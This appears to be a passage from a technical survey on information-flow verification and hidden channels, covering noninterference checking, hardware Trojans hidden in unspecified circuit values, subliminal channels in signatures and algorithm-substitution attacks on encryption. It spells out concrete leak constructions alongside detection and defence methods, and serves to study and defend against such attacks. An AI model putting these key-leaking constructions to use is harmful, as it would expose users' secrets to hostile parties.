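That change from "for every" to "there exists" largely determines how much computation the check takes. If a formula has no such change, the tool can check pairs of states in two copies of the system. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs, which is still feasible. If the formula does have one, the tool has to determine for which pairs of runs no suitable third run exists, and this can mean tracking sets of states instead of single ones. Even 20 states have more than a million subsets. Checking a formula with no change takes memory that is only logarithmic in the size of the system (on a machine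 that can guess), while one change puts the problem among the hardest solvable with polynomial memory. Each further change can add another exponential to the memory needed, and no fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas. Checking a finite system is still always possible in principle.

The 2014 paper came with a prototype checker for part of the logic. Later research tools such as AutoHyper and HyperQB accept formulas that mix the two kinds of quantifier. AutoHyper builds the automata explicitly, which suits small systems, and HyperQB examines runs only up to a chosen length. An ordinary industrial tool may be enough for the strict form. The slide deck *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions TLA* recommends self-composition in TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker that companies already use.

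Reineke (2026) notes in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that commercial processor designs are typically closed, so outsiders cannot analyse them formally. Researchers therefore tend to study open processors based on RISC-V, a freely available instruction set. These processors range from simple designs to complex ones that execute instructions speculatively.

### Deciding who can see what

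Before anyone can prove noninterference, someone has to label every input and output as public or secret. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages: find out what security a community of users needs, state it formally, model the system, and verify the model. They regard only the last stage as purely mathematical.

Even the login manager is awkward to label, because what counts as secret depends on the observer. Bob knows his own password, so for him it is public and everyone else's is secret, while Ann needs a different labelling. Account names are public to a logged-in user but secret from someone who has not logged in, who should get an empty list. The customer therefore needs a condition for each kind of observer, plus one for each group whose members might cooperate.

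The customer also has to decide what an observer can perceive, because the verdict on the same code depends on it. Three of the programs below are variants that Jaeger and Hardin describe. The comparison assumes that writing the encoded password always takes the same time.

| Program | Observer sees the final list | Observer also sees the delay | Observer also sees earlier output values |
|---|---|---|---|
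| Always sorts | passes | passes | passes |
| Sorts or reverses, depending on the password | fails | fails | fails |
| Sorts, after a delay that depends on the password | passes | fails | fails |
| Writes the encoded password, then the sorted list | passes | passes | fails |

A hostile author who knows the observer model can look for a channel it leaves out. Leakage contracts are an attempt to write down such a model for a processor by listing what each instruction may reveal to an attacker. Reineke describes a simple processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles for any other division. Its contract must state that each division reveals the divisor, but it can leave out the dividend. A program is secure under the contract if what an attacker may observe does not depend on the secrets.

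A program can satisfy an incomplete contract and still leak a secret. One of Reineke's sample contracts lists only the second operand of each multiplication and the address of each memory access. Under it, a program that branches on a secret and returns one of two numbers counts as secure, but on most simple pipelined processors the two branches take different times. To rule out such leaks, the processor has to meet a two-run condition: if an attacker can tell two executions apart, the contract must assign them different observations.

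Whether a program finishes can also leak information. Some definitions of noninterference ignore this because it is hard to prove that every program terminates. They treat two runs as equivalent if the output of one is the beginning of the other's. For example, a program might print 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches the secret number, then hang. With a secret of 3 it prints 0 to 3, and with a secret of 5 it prints 0 to 5. The shorter output is the beginning of the longer one, so the program satisfies these definitions, although anyone watching the output can learn the secret.

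### Exceptions for information that has to come out

Strict noninterference rejects every working login prompt, because the prompt's response depends on the secret password. If somebody types 3, the prompt accepts it in a run where the password is 3 and refuses it in a run where it is 11. To allow this, the policy needs a declassification, a stated exception for a particular piece of secret information. In *Report on safe information release*, Askarov, Barthe and colleagues consider such exceptions essential for practical use and say the difficulty is telling intended releases from unintended leaks.

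In a two-copy proof, the prover handles an exception by adding an assumption. For a typed entry a, the prover may assume that p = a in the first copy exactly when p′ = a in the second, and must then show that the prompt gives the same response in both. If a matches neither password, the two responses must be identical, including the wording of any error message.

The wording of the exception determines how much an attacker can learn. A carelessly worded policy might release the result of "comparing the password with a number the user supplies". This would reveal whether p < a as well as whether p = a, so it would permit Jaeger and Hardin's original leak, in which every call halves the range of possible passwords. If the policy released only whether p = a, a wrong entry would exclude just one password.

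An exception can also be too broad. If the policy exempts the whole login operation, a hostile developer can send password bits through any part of its output that the specification leaves open, such as an error code. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt "trusted" processes from the general policy, and preferred a precise rule for how each process may interact with the rest of the system.

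Even a precise exception lets an observer learn whatever can be worked out from the released facts. Goguen and Meseguer expressly leave out logical or statistical inferences that users draw from information they are authorised to have. If a policy allows a program to release both the total of a department's salaries and the total without one employee, an observer can subtract to find that employee's salary, even though the program has obeyed the policy.

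### Secrets and messages written into the code

A planted message is identical in both copies of the program, so the two-copy proof succeeds. The proof also misses a key written into the code as a constant, because it never compares runs with different keys and so can't detect that the output depends on the key. The customer can fix this by having the developer replace the constant with a named secret input and prove noninterference for every pair of values. This suits a device whose factory inserts the key after the developer has finished, since the customer knows that the key exists and where it goes. It doesn't help with a number that the customer doesn't recognise as a secret.

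In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that a proper account of causes requires treating programs as explicit inputs to a system. A planted message is then a flow of information from the program's author to the reader. This is hard to turn into a usable test. A program is supposed to determine its output, so forbidding the output to depend on the program would rule out useful programs along with malicious ones.

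### Keeping untrusted input away from trusted output

Noninterference also has an integrity version, which replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". Any two runs with the same trusted inputs must have the same trusted outputs, whatever their untrusted inputs. Finkbeiner notes in *Temporal Hyperproperties* that both secrecy and integrity require comparing runs. Goguen and Meseguer's first example already fits the integrity version. If the commands that create, change or delete a file do not interfere with a user, nothing anyone does with those commands can alter what that user reads from the file.

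A noninterference proof gives some protection against latent triggers. Suppose the hidden condition in Jaeger and Hardin's airlock is a particular radio message, and the policy treats radio messages as untrusted and the door controls as a trusted output. Two runs with the same crew commands, only one of which includes that message, would then move the doors differently, and the proof would fail. The policy has to count the doors' positions during an operation as output, because their final positions are the same in both runs.

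This check misses a trigger that depends only on trusted input, such as the date, the number of calls so far or a particular sequence of crew commands. It also misses harmful behaviour that needs no trigger, because that behaviour occurs in both runs.

Many systems have to act on untrusted input, so the policy again needs exceptions. Anybody can type at a login prompt, and the system uses what they type to decide whether to admit them. If the policy lets that decision depend on the typed text in any way, a program with a universal password satisfies it. If the decision may depend only on whether the text matches the stored password, the program violates the policy, because it accepts the universal password and rejects other entries that don't match either. A complete functional specification of the login would also rule out the universal password. The integrity condition is more useful for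 behaviour that the functional specification leaves open, provided somebody has thought to label that behaviour as a trusted output.

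## Chips that leak keys through values nobody specified

Chip designers often mark what a specification leaves open. When they describe a circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, they write X, called a don't-care, wherever a value doesn't matter. A synthesis tool, which turns the description into logic gates, replaces each X with 0 or 1, whichever needs less circuitry. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, found that the control unit of a cryptographic processor grew by 8% when every X was set to 0 instead of being left to the tool.

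An attacker can also use the freedom that unspecified values leave. A hardware Trojan is malicious circuitry hidden in a chip. A dishonest employee, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or a compromised design tool could insert one. Most Trojans that researchers have proposed violate the specification, but only after a rare trigger, such as a particular value on a bus. Fern's Trojans change only unspecified values, so they never violate the specification.

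### An unused control value that outputs the key

Fern's smallest example is a circuit with four bits of data, a secret four-bit key and a two-bit control value that selects what to do with the data. The designer needs only three operations, so the fourth control value, 11, gets an X. The Trojan is a single extra line of Verilog that outputs the key in this case. With data 1010 and key 0110, the circuit behaves as follows:

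| Control | Operation | Honest output | Output with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | pass the data through | 1010 | 1010 |
| 01 | flip the data bits where the key has a 1 (XOR) | 1100 | 1100 |
| 10 | flip every data bit | 0101 | 0101 |
| 11 | unspecified | anything | 0110 |

Fern calls the example contrived, and it does make the attack look more useful than it is. Anyone who knows the data can already recover the key by XORing the data with the output for control value 01, so the Trojan helps only an observer who doesn't know the data.

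Engineers usually use an equivalence checker to confirm that a later version of a design behaves like a trusted earlier one. Fern used a commercial checker to compare the original Verilog with the altered Verilog, and then with gates that contained the Trojan, and the checker found no difference either time. Because of the X, the original describes a family of circuits, and the checker only confirms that the new circuit belongs to that family. Testing every possible input would not reveal the Trojan either, since no output is wrong.

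An attacker can use a don't-care only if the circuit can reach the situation in which it applies and the value chosen affects something the attacker can observe. Fern's second example has six don't-care bits, of which only one meets both conditions. The circuit has a counter that runs from 0 to 4 and selects a pattern. Four of the bits belong to counter values above 4, which never occur. The other two apply when the counter is 4, but the circuit ANDs each of them with one of the counter's bits before it can affect the output. Because 4 is 100 in binary, one of the two is ANDed with 1 and keeps its value, while the other is ANDed with 0 and always becomes 0.

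Fern finds the dangerous bits automatically by making two copies of the circuit, one with the don't-care being tested set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. An equivalence checker then searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. The remaining don't-cares are treated as free inputs, because the value of one may determine whether another affects the outputs.

### What it costs to fill in the don't-cares

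Fern's larger example is a publicly available elliptic-curve processor with more than 300,000 gates. It adds a point P on a curve to itself k times, where k is secret. P and the result can be public because computing k from them is very difficult.

The calculation passes through a series of numbered states, and the result is ready in state 38. In state 15, two don't-care bits leave open whether the processor writes to a bank of registers, and at which address. One of those registers feeds an output of the chip, which makes that output unspecified in state 15 too. Fern's Trojan puts the key on that output. The final result is still correct, and engineers normally ignore the outputs halfway through a calculation.

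The processor has 538 don't-care bits. Fern's method classified 35 as definitely dangerous, including the two that the Trojan uses, 272 as possibly dangerous and 231 as safe. Fern then replaced them with zeros in stages and measured how much two modules of the processor grew:

| Don't-cares replaced | Growth of the control unit | Growth of the second module |
|---|---|---|
| 35 definitely dangerous | 0.04% | has none of these |
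| These and the 272 possibly dangerous | 1.80% | 3.87% |
| All 538 | 8.00% | 3.87% |

The middle group is large because the equivalence check does not test whether the circuit can ever reach the state in question. The software Fern used could not work out all the reachable states, but a separate commercial tool showed that 39 of the 272 bits can never apply. The other 233 are in the second module, where another signal seems to block them, although Fern did not prove this formally.

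A designer can therefore remove the X bits confirmed as dangerous while giving up almost none of the saving, and can also remove the doubtful ones and still keep most of the saving in the control unit. This method is meant to prevent Trojans and doesn't detect one that is already there. It requires a Trojan-free version of the Verilog with the X's still in it, which an attacker who wrote the first version would not supply.

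### Hidden traffic on an idle bus

Much of a chip's unspecified behaviour isn't marked with an X. Fern gives the example of a queue, a circuit that stores items and returns them in the order they arrived. When the signal read_enable is 1, the next item appears on the output read_data. Nobody specifies what read_data should be when read_enable is 0, because the rest of the chip isn't supposed to use it then. A Trojan can connect a secret to read_data during those cycles and switch back to the stored items when read_enable is 1.

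A bus, the shared wiring between processors, memory and other components, offers the same opportunity on a larger scale. In AXI4, a widely used bus protocol from the chip designer ARM, a signal called VALID indicates that the data lines are carrying real data. When VALID is 0, the lines may carry anything, and Fern's Trojan uses these idle cycles to send its own data. The Trojan uses the write strobes to let the receiver distinguish hidden data from meaningless leftovers. These four bits normally indicate which bytes of the data are in use, but they are also unspecified when VALID is 0.

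Fern first tried this in a simulation of a bus connecting three processors to two simple adders. The Trojan let each adder see the data that processors read from the other. The strobes were 0001 in normal use, and the Trojan set them to 1001 to mark its data. ARM supplies assertions, rules that a simulator checks while the design runs, to test whether a bus follows the protocol. None of them failed. The Trojan added at most 3% to the circuitry, or 1.7% in a system with four processors and six other components, and did not slow the design.

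The second demonstration ran on real hardware, a Xilinx Zynq chip running Linux. An administrator's program copied data from one protected memory address to another. During the copy, the altered bus changed the strobes from 1111 to 1110, which triggered a second Trojan in the controller of a different memory to save the data there. An ordinary user, who could read that memory but not the protected addresses, found the administrator's data in it. The channel copies 32 bits at a time. The two Trojans increased the number of flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) in the programmable part of the chip by 0.9%, from 4,766 to 4,809, and the number of lookup tables, which perform the logic, by 1.2%. The clock speed stayed the same.

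A designer could close the channel by requiring every line to be 0 when VALID is 0, but this would add a switch to each of hundreds of lines. Fern suggests fixing only the strobes and other signals that could mark hidden data. The data lines could still carry secrets, but the receiver would have trouble recognising them. A designer could instead leave the circuit alone and add a rule to the tests, for example that the strobes must keep their last valid value while the bus is idle. This takes no chip area, but somebody has to write such rules by hand.

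Tools designed to find Trojans miss these too. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) names three such tools, including FANCI and VeriTrust, that look for the circuitry behind a rare trigger. A Trojan that breaks the specification needs a rare trigger because ordinary tests would otherwise expose it. The queue and bus Trojans don't need one and can be active whenever the queue isn't being read or the bus is idle, which happens often.

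### Asking a solver whether an idle value matters

Fern and colleagues' detection test starts from a simple observation. If a signal x is unspecified under a condition C, the rest of the chip should ignore x while C holds. To check this, they build a formula f for each output of the design and make two copies of it, with x replaced by x₀ in one and by x₁ in the other. They then ask a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, about:

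C ∧ (f with x₀ ⊕ f with x₁)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊕ is true when the two copies differ. Everything except x is the same in both. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, x can change the output when it should have no effect, and an engineer needs to find out why. If no such values exist, x cannot affect that output while C holds.

For the queue, x is read_data and C is read_enable = 0. Suppose the chip outputs read_data when read_enable is 1, and 0 otherwise. While C holds, both copies output 0, so the formula can't be true. If the chip instead always outputs read_data, the copies differ when x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1, and the solver flags x.

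The solver would flag this second chip even if the queue had no Trojan, because the test checks where the value of x can go, regardless of where it came from. Like noninterference, the test compares two runs, but it varies the idle signal instead of the secret, so the engineer doesn't have to say which data is secret. The test also needs no exception for an encryption chip's normal output, which has to depend on the key. And it would flag a route out of the chip even if the route carried only a planted message, which noninterference misses.

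Fern and colleagues tried the test on two designs, each with and without a Trojan. The first is an adder connected to an AXI bus, with a register that uses only one of its 32 bits. The Trojan takes four bits of hidden data from the idle bus and stores them in the unused part of the register, where a malicious program can read them. The second is a UART, a component that sends data out of the chip over a serial line. Only a processor or other bus controller should be able to write to the UART's registers, but the Trojan lets another component on the bus write to them and so send data off the chip.

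| | Adder | UART |
|---|---|---|
| Size without the Trojan | 839 gates | 5,829 gates |
| Size with the Trojan | 877 gates | 5,836 gates |
| Pairs of x and C tested | 4 | 3 |
| Pairs flagged without the Trojan | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs flagged with the Trojan | 2 | 3 |
| Time without the Trojan | 0.61 seconds | 8.59 seconds |
| Time with the Trojan | 0.69 seconds | 8.63 seconds |

The test caught both Trojans, including one that added only seven gates, and raised no false alarms. But seven pairs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and both designs are tiny compared with a modern chip, which can have billions of transistors. Fern and colleagues say the size of design they can handle depends on how reliably their software reads Verilog.

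They also tried a commercial equivalence checker in place of the solver, since such checkers already handle industrial designs. It gave the same results on the adder but failed on the UART. The checker was combinational, so it examined the logic between storage cells and treated whatever entered a cell as an output. The UART stores incoming bus signals before using them, so x goes directly into a cell. Setting x to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other therefore always produces a difference, even in a design without a Trojan. If the engineer sets the checker to ignore storage cells, it misses the Trojan, which uses the stored copy of x. The solver avoids this problem because its formulas trace each output back through the storage cells to the original signal. An equivalence checker could do something similar by joining several copies of the circuit, one for each clock cycle, if the engineer knows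 how many cycles are needed.

### Listing the idle values

The test covers only the pairs of x and C that someone has listed, and Fern and colleagues concede that identifying them is "still far from complete". A standard bus is relatively easy because its protocol specifies when each signal matters. The adder's four pairs cover all its inputs except the clock and reset signals. Elsewhere in a chip, the engineer has to think of values that nobody thought important enough to specify.

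Fern's dissertation looks for unspecified behaviour with mutation testing, which inserts small errors into a design to check whether its tests detect them. If an error changes something an attacker can observe and every test still passes, the behaviour it affects is either unspecified or badly tested. Fern inserted 1,183 errors into the UART, and a professional suite of 80 tests missed 110 of them. Of these, 78 changed neither what an attacker could observe nor the record of which functions the tests had exercised, which left 32 to examine by hand.

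The three inserted errors that Fern's method ranked as most dangerous each replaced an AND with an OR in the condition for putting data on the bus. The UART then changed its data lines during write operations, when nobody reads them. Fern used this gap to build a Trojan that leaks 32 bits in every write. One new rule was enough to catch it: the data lines may change only after a reset or when the UART is answering a read request. The drawback of mutation testing is that each inserted error can require another run of the whole test suite.

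In 2019, Fern and Cheng's *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots* presented a way to produce the list with less work. An assertion typically has the form "if this condition holds, that signal must have this value". Their software records whether any assertion is checking a given signal in each clock cycle of a simulation. It then summarises the unchecked cycles as conditions and passes these to the solver. If the signal is an output, comparing two values of it would be pointless because they differ by definition, so the solver instead checks whether the output stays at 0, stays at 1 or keeps its previous value while the condition holds.

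They tried this on a queue and found four conditions under which no assertion checked its output. Three were harmless. The fourth exposed a bug unrelated to any Trojan. If a user read from an empty queue while writing to it, the queue returned random data instead of the new item. The method also caught a Trojan that they had added to the queue.

For an adder on an AXI bus, ARM's 48 assertions left 31 unchecked conditions. Finding and testing them took about five seconds. In the version without a Trojan, the solver cleared 27 and flagged four. Two concerned data that could change during a reset of the adder, which Fern and Cheng considered a possible leak. They accept that the other two were false alarms. So the clean record in the 2017 tests seems to have depended partly on a short list experts chose by hand.

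The method also depends on good tests, because a condition that never occurs in simulation doesn't get onto the list. And it examines only signals whose values at least one assertion checks, although a hostile author might well choose a signal that no assertion covers.

In *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, Dai and Yavuz don't need a list, but they address a narrower kind of freedom. Many circuits move through numbered states, and some of the available numbers go unused. An audio-compression circuit they studied in 2022 stores its state in three bits, which allows eight states, but it uses only 0 to 5. If it entered state 6 or 7, it would return to its idle state. They call a step from an unreachable state to a reachable one a don't-care transition. Their sample Trojan is triggered by such a step and falsely signals that the output is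 ready. An attacker first has to force the circuit into state 6 or 7, for example by briefly disturbing its power supply.

Their software first works out which states the circuit can reach from its starting point. It then examines a single clock cycle from every state, including the unreachable ones. If a reachable state and an unreachable state both lead to the same next state, the circuit's outputs and stored values should match. If they don't, the software follows the circuit further to see what the difference leads to. The method needs no specification or trusted copy of the design, and Dai and Yavuz report no false alarms on their test circuits. They recommend checking the finished gates as well as the Verilog, because the synthesis tool may add don't-care transitions. The method does not detect a Trojan that responds to a secret sequence of inputs by entering a normally unreachable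 state, and it isn't designed to find hidden data on an idle bus.

### Don't-cares inside a fully specified circuit

A specification that fixes the output for every input still leaves don't-cares inside the circuit. If one wire carries A and another carries "B and not A", they can never both be 1. A circuit can therefore include logic that outputs the key when both are 1 and still give the correct output for every input. Hu, Zhang and colleagues built Trojans this way in *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (2017). An equivalence checker correctly reports that the circuits with and without the Trojan compute the same function.

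The attacker makes the impossible combination occur by running the chip too fast. Signals take time to travel through gates, and the two wires have paths of different lengths. At the right speed, one storage cell captures its new value in time while the other still holds an old one, so both can be 1 at once.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated this on a chip designed to run AES, a standard encryption method, at 100 MHz. At that speed, random inputs produced each of the 256 possible values of an output byte about equally often. At 232 MHz, one value stood out in each of the 16 output bytes, and together these values were the complete key. At 260 MHz, both storage cells failed and the pattern faded. This attack is harder to carry out than the bus leak because the attacker needs control of the chip's clock and access to its outputs.

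Synthesis tools sometimes remove such a Trojan by accident, because it is redundant circuitry. In one test circuit, Hu and colleagues inserted 588 Trojans that each relied on an impossible combination. A standard optimisation left 359, and more thorough ones left 171 and 22. An optimisation that specifically looks for don't-cares, run at high effort, removed them all, both in this circuit and in the other ten tested. It was less successful with a second type of Trojan, which changes an internal value only when that value can't affect the output. In the first circuit, 19 of 144 survived.

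An attacker can make removal harder by placing storage cells between the Trojan and the logic that makes the combination impossible, because most optimisations analyse only the logic between storage cells. Hu and colleagues suggest gradually raising the clock speed during testing, as an attacker would. They also recommend tracking how secret information flows through the gates, including in states the circuit should never reach.

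## Encryption and signatures whose random choices carry the key

Many cryptographic specifications require a program to make a random choice, because a predictable one would be unsafe. If a program always encrypted "yes" the same way under a given key, an eavesdropper could see when the sender repeated it. With public-key encryption, where anybody can encrypt, the eavesdropper could also encrypt every likely message and look for a match. Programs usually prevent this by mixing in a fresh random number each time, often a 128-bit initialisation vector (IV) sent with the ciphertext (the encrypted message). With a 128-bit IV, each message has 2¹²⁸ correct ciphertexts under the same key.

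The choice of IV can carry an entire 128-bit key. The specification may require the IV to be uniformly random, but Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) point out in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* what they call "the danger of choice": nobody can tell from a program's outputs whether its IVs were chosen that way.

### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the danger in 1983 with a story about two prisoners in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message. The prisoners accept, provided they can check that each message is genuine. To plan an escape, they have to hide information in messages that the warden reads and approves. Simmons called this hidden route a subliminal channel.

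The problem arose in arms control. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, refers to systems for verifying a nuclear test ban. In these systems, the host of the communication channel receives a decryption key to confirm that each report contains only the agreed data. But if every report has two valid ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text, the sender can transmit one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the report, finds the expected text and correctly concludes that the text hides nothing. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts the text with each to see which ciphertext the sender used.

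### A second message inside a signature

Simmons found much more room in digital signatures, which let anybody check who wrote a message. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer publishes a prime p, a base w and a public key k = wᵘ (mod p), and keeps u secret. To sign a message m, the signer:

1. picks a random number r that has no common factor with p−1;
2. computes x = wʳ (mod p);
3. finds y such that m = ux + ry (mod p−1).

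The signature is the pair (x, y). Anybody can check it by confirming that kˣxʸ = wᵐ (mod p).

To use the subliminal channel, the signer replaces r with a hidden message. Take p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, which makes the public key 8. To sign the message 9 and hide the number 7, the signer computes x = 5⁷ = 17 (mod 23). The signer then sets y = 15, because 6 × 17 + 7 × 15 = 207, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22. The signature (17, 15) passes the check. A receiver who knows u recovers 7 by subtracting 6 × 17 from 9 and dividing the result by 15, all modulo 22.

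A signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. According to Simmons, one third carries the message, one third provides the authentication, and the remaining third is free to carry a hidden message of the same length as the open one. *Eliminating Broadband Covert Channels in DSA-Like Signatures* (Fionov and Klevtsov, 2021) puts the capacity of covert channels in DSA, a standard derived from ElGamal's scheme, at several bits to about 256 bits per signature.

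The drawback of this channel for the prisoners is that the receiver needs u, the signer's secret key, and so could forge the signer's messages. A hostile author would prefer to use the equation to recover u from a known r. If the author knows that the program used r = 7, then u is (9 − 7 × 15) divided by 17, which is 6 modulo 22, so a single signature reveals the signing key. The program could calculate each r from the message and a key known to its author, so that the values look random to everyone else.

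### Leaking an encryption key through valid ciphertexts

After press reports about how American and British spy agencies defeated encryption on the internet, Bellare and colleagues studied algorithm-substitution attacks, in which somebody replaces an encryption program with an altered one. They had no evidence that anyone was using such attacks. The altered program has access to the user's key and contains a second key that belongs to the attacker. Its ciphertexts have to decrypt normally, or users would notice.

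In the simplest attack, the program encrypts the user's key under the attacker's key and uses the result as the IV. Anyone with the attacker's key can then recover the user's key from one ciphertext. Because a repeated IV would look suspicious, the program must do this only once and keep a record that it has done so. If the machine resets and loses the record, the program will use the same IV again.

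Another version keeps no record of which key bits it has leaked. It makes each 128-bit IV by encrypting one randomly chosen bit of the user's key together with seven bits that give its position and 120 random bits. Some positions repeat before others appear, so recovering a k-bit key takes about k ln k ciphertexts by the paper's approximation, or about 620 for a 128-bit key.

Unlike these attacks, the biased-ciphertext attack doesn't need an IV that the attacker can read from the ciphertext. It uses a keyed function F that turns any ciphertext into 0 or 1, with results that look random to anyone without the attacker's key. To send the next bit of the user's key, the program encrypts the message repeatedly, with a new random number each time, until F of the ciphertext equals that bit. It then outputs that ciphertext.

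Each draw has an even chance of matching, so the program needs two tries per bit on average. A 128-bit key takes 128 ciphertexts and about 256 encryptions. The attacker intercepts the ciphertexts, computes F for each and reads off the key, whatever the messages were. The attack fails only if no available random number gives the right bit. Even seven bits of randomness provide 128 numbers to try, and the chance that all of them give the wrong bit is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

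A proof that decryption always recovers the original message still holds for the altered program, because every ciphertext it produces could also have come from the unaltered program.

### What the undetectability theorem assumes

Bellare and colleagues prove that users cannot detect the biased-ciphertext attack by examining ciphertexts, even if they know their own keys and choose the messages. If a scheme has d possible random numbers and a tester examines q ciphertexts, the tester's advantage over guessing is at most q/2ᵈ plus the tester's advantage in telling F from a truly random function. With seven bits of randomness (d = 128) and a million ciphertexts, the first term is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁸.

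This is because F is equally likely to favour any ciphertext. Someone who knows F can see that the program always picks ciphertexts with the right value, but to anyone else each possible ciphertext appears with almost exactly its normal probability.

The theorem applies to schemes that use randomness and keep no record of earlier messages. It also assumes that different random numbers always give different ciphertexts for the same message, although a similar result holds if every ciphertext comes from the same number of random numbers. Unlike these schemes, the altered program keeps a counter. Resetting the counter makes detection somewhat easier, but apparently not enough to matter when there are many possible random numbers. If the reset also makes the machine reuse its random numbers, users may be able to detect the attack.

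The tester in the theorem sees only ciphertexts, not how long they take to produce. An honest program encrypts each message once, while the altered one may encrypt it once, twice or five times, so a tester who could time the program precisely might notice the difference.

A person who reads the code can find the loop and the embedded key, but if a variant embeds only a public key, that person still could not read the users' traffic. Code may also go unread or be misunderstood. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) notes that a faulty random number generator in Debian's version of the open-source library OpenSSL went undiscovered for more than two years.

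### The attack as steganography

Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that algorithm-substitution attacks are a form of steganography. In the standard theory of steganography, a warden tries to tell documents that carry a hidden message from ordinary ones. When the documents are ciphertexts, the proof shows how to convert any undetectable and reliable attack into a secure and reliable way to hide messages, and vice versa.

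The loop that discards unsuitable ciphertexts was already familiar in steganography and goes back to a 1996 idea of Ross Anderson's. The same method works on any randomised algorithm whose output is unpredictable enough, and it can send any data the author likes, including a planted message. No undetectable attack works on a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input.

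The program can hide several bits in each ciphertext if it tries more random numbers. To match t bits at once, it needs 2ᵗ tries on average. For a 128-bit key:

| Bits per ciphertext | Average tries per ciphertext | Ciphertexts needed | Total encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 128 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8 | 524,288 |

Hiding two bits in each ciphertext takes no more total work than hiding one, but the work grows quickly beyond two. A universal attack is one that works on every sufficiently random encryption scheme and needs no knowledge of the scheme's internal design. Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that the number of bits such an attack can hide in each ciphertext is at most proportional to the logarithm of the key length. The proof treats a hash function as perfectly random and assumes that the attack outputs only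 ciphertexts it got by running the honest encryption algorithm.

This bound offers little protection to someone who receives a program from a hostile author. The author knows which scheme the program implements and can write to the IV directly, as in the attack that leaks all 128 bits at once. To prove their bound, Berndt and Liśkiewicz had to construct a scheme that prevents this by hashing the random number before using it as the IV. The receiver never sees the original random number, so a hostile author who writes the whole program can skip the hash and put the encrypted key in the IV anyway.

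### Why noninterference does not settle the matter

Plain noninterference rejects the unaltered encryption program as well as the altered ones, because changing the key changes the ciphertext. The policy must therefore make an exception that declassifies ciphertexts. If the exception covers the entire ciphertext, it also covers the choice of IV, and the altered programs comply.

A narrower policy could treat the machine's random numbers as an input and require two runs with the same random numbers to use the same IV, whatever the keys and messages. It would accept an honest program that copies a random number into the IV and reject one that puts an encrypted key there. It would also reject the biased-ciphertext program, because that program discards different candidates under different keys.

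To prove this, the verifier needs the code and a scheme in which the random choice is separate from the rest of the ciphertext. The proof also does not cover where the random numbers come from. If the program's author can predict them, the two runs still match, and the author may be able to work out any keys the same generator produces later.

### Allowing only one valid ciphertext

Bellare and colleagues' defence removes the choice. In a scheme with unique ciphertexts, the receiver will accept at most one ciphertext for a given message, key, position in the conversation and unencrypted header, if there is one. If an altered program's output always decrypts correctly, it must be exactly what the unaltered program would have sent. The attacker's advantage is then zero, regardless of computing power.

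Their sample scheme hides the repetition of messages without using randomness by putting a counter in front of each message before encrypting it. The receiver keeps its own counter and rejects any ciphertext whose number doesn't match. Most practical schemes that take a nonce, a value meant to be used only once, can work this way if the nonce is a counter. Sender and receiver must keep their counters in step, so the method suits a reliable connection that delivers messages in order.

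Making the honest program deterministic prevents leaks of the key only if the receiver also rejects any output the honest program would not produce. Suppose the honest program ends every ciphertext with a zero byte, which the receiver ignores. A hostile author can put eight bits of the key there instead, and every message still decrypts.

In *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015) later challenged this defence's assumption that altered ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. They consider it an artificial and severe limit on the attacker. For example, a program could encrypt normally until somebody gives it one particular message, which acts as a latent trigger, and then output the key. The receiver would see a single failed decryption and could mistake it for a transmission error.

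*Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, by Armour and Poettering, attacks the receiving program in schemes that earlier work had considered safe because of uniqueness. (AEAD is encryption that also detects tampering.) The uniqueness theorem restricts what the sender's program can output, but a hostile receiving program can still choose which ciphertexts to accept. An attacker who can send it forged ciphertexts and see whether it accepts them could learn something about the key from each response.

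Colombo and Vizár (2025) consider an attacker who both replaces the encryption algorithm and extracts key material from the device by other means. Earlier researchers had found schemes that resist either attack alone, but Colombo and Vizár describe a realistic combined attack and prove that no symmetric encryption scheme (one in which sender and receiver share a key) can withstand it by itself.

Bellare and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing and through the other parts of a protocol that uses encryption. During a key exchange, for instance, a program may have to send a random nonce, which could contain the key the two sides are about to use.

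### Checking a deterministic signature

A signer can also avoid fresh randomness by computing r from the secret key and the message with a fixed function, so the same message always gets the same signature. This protects an honest signer with a poor random number generator, but it protects only weakly against a hostile author.

In the earlier example, (17, 15) and (10, 5) are both valid signatures on the message 9; the second comes from r = 3. Anyone with the public key can check both, but only someone with the secret key can calculate which one the fixed function would have produced. A signer can therefore break the rule that makes the scheme deterministic and still produce signatures that pass the check.

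A tester could request two signatures on the same message and check whether they match. A hostile program passes this test if it calculates r from the message and its author's key, because that method is also deterministic. The owner of the secret key could load it into a second program by an unrelated author and compare the signatures. This comparison is impossible if the key was created inside a device that never releases it. The tester could load a known test key into such a device, but a hostile program might produce ordinary signatures for test keys.

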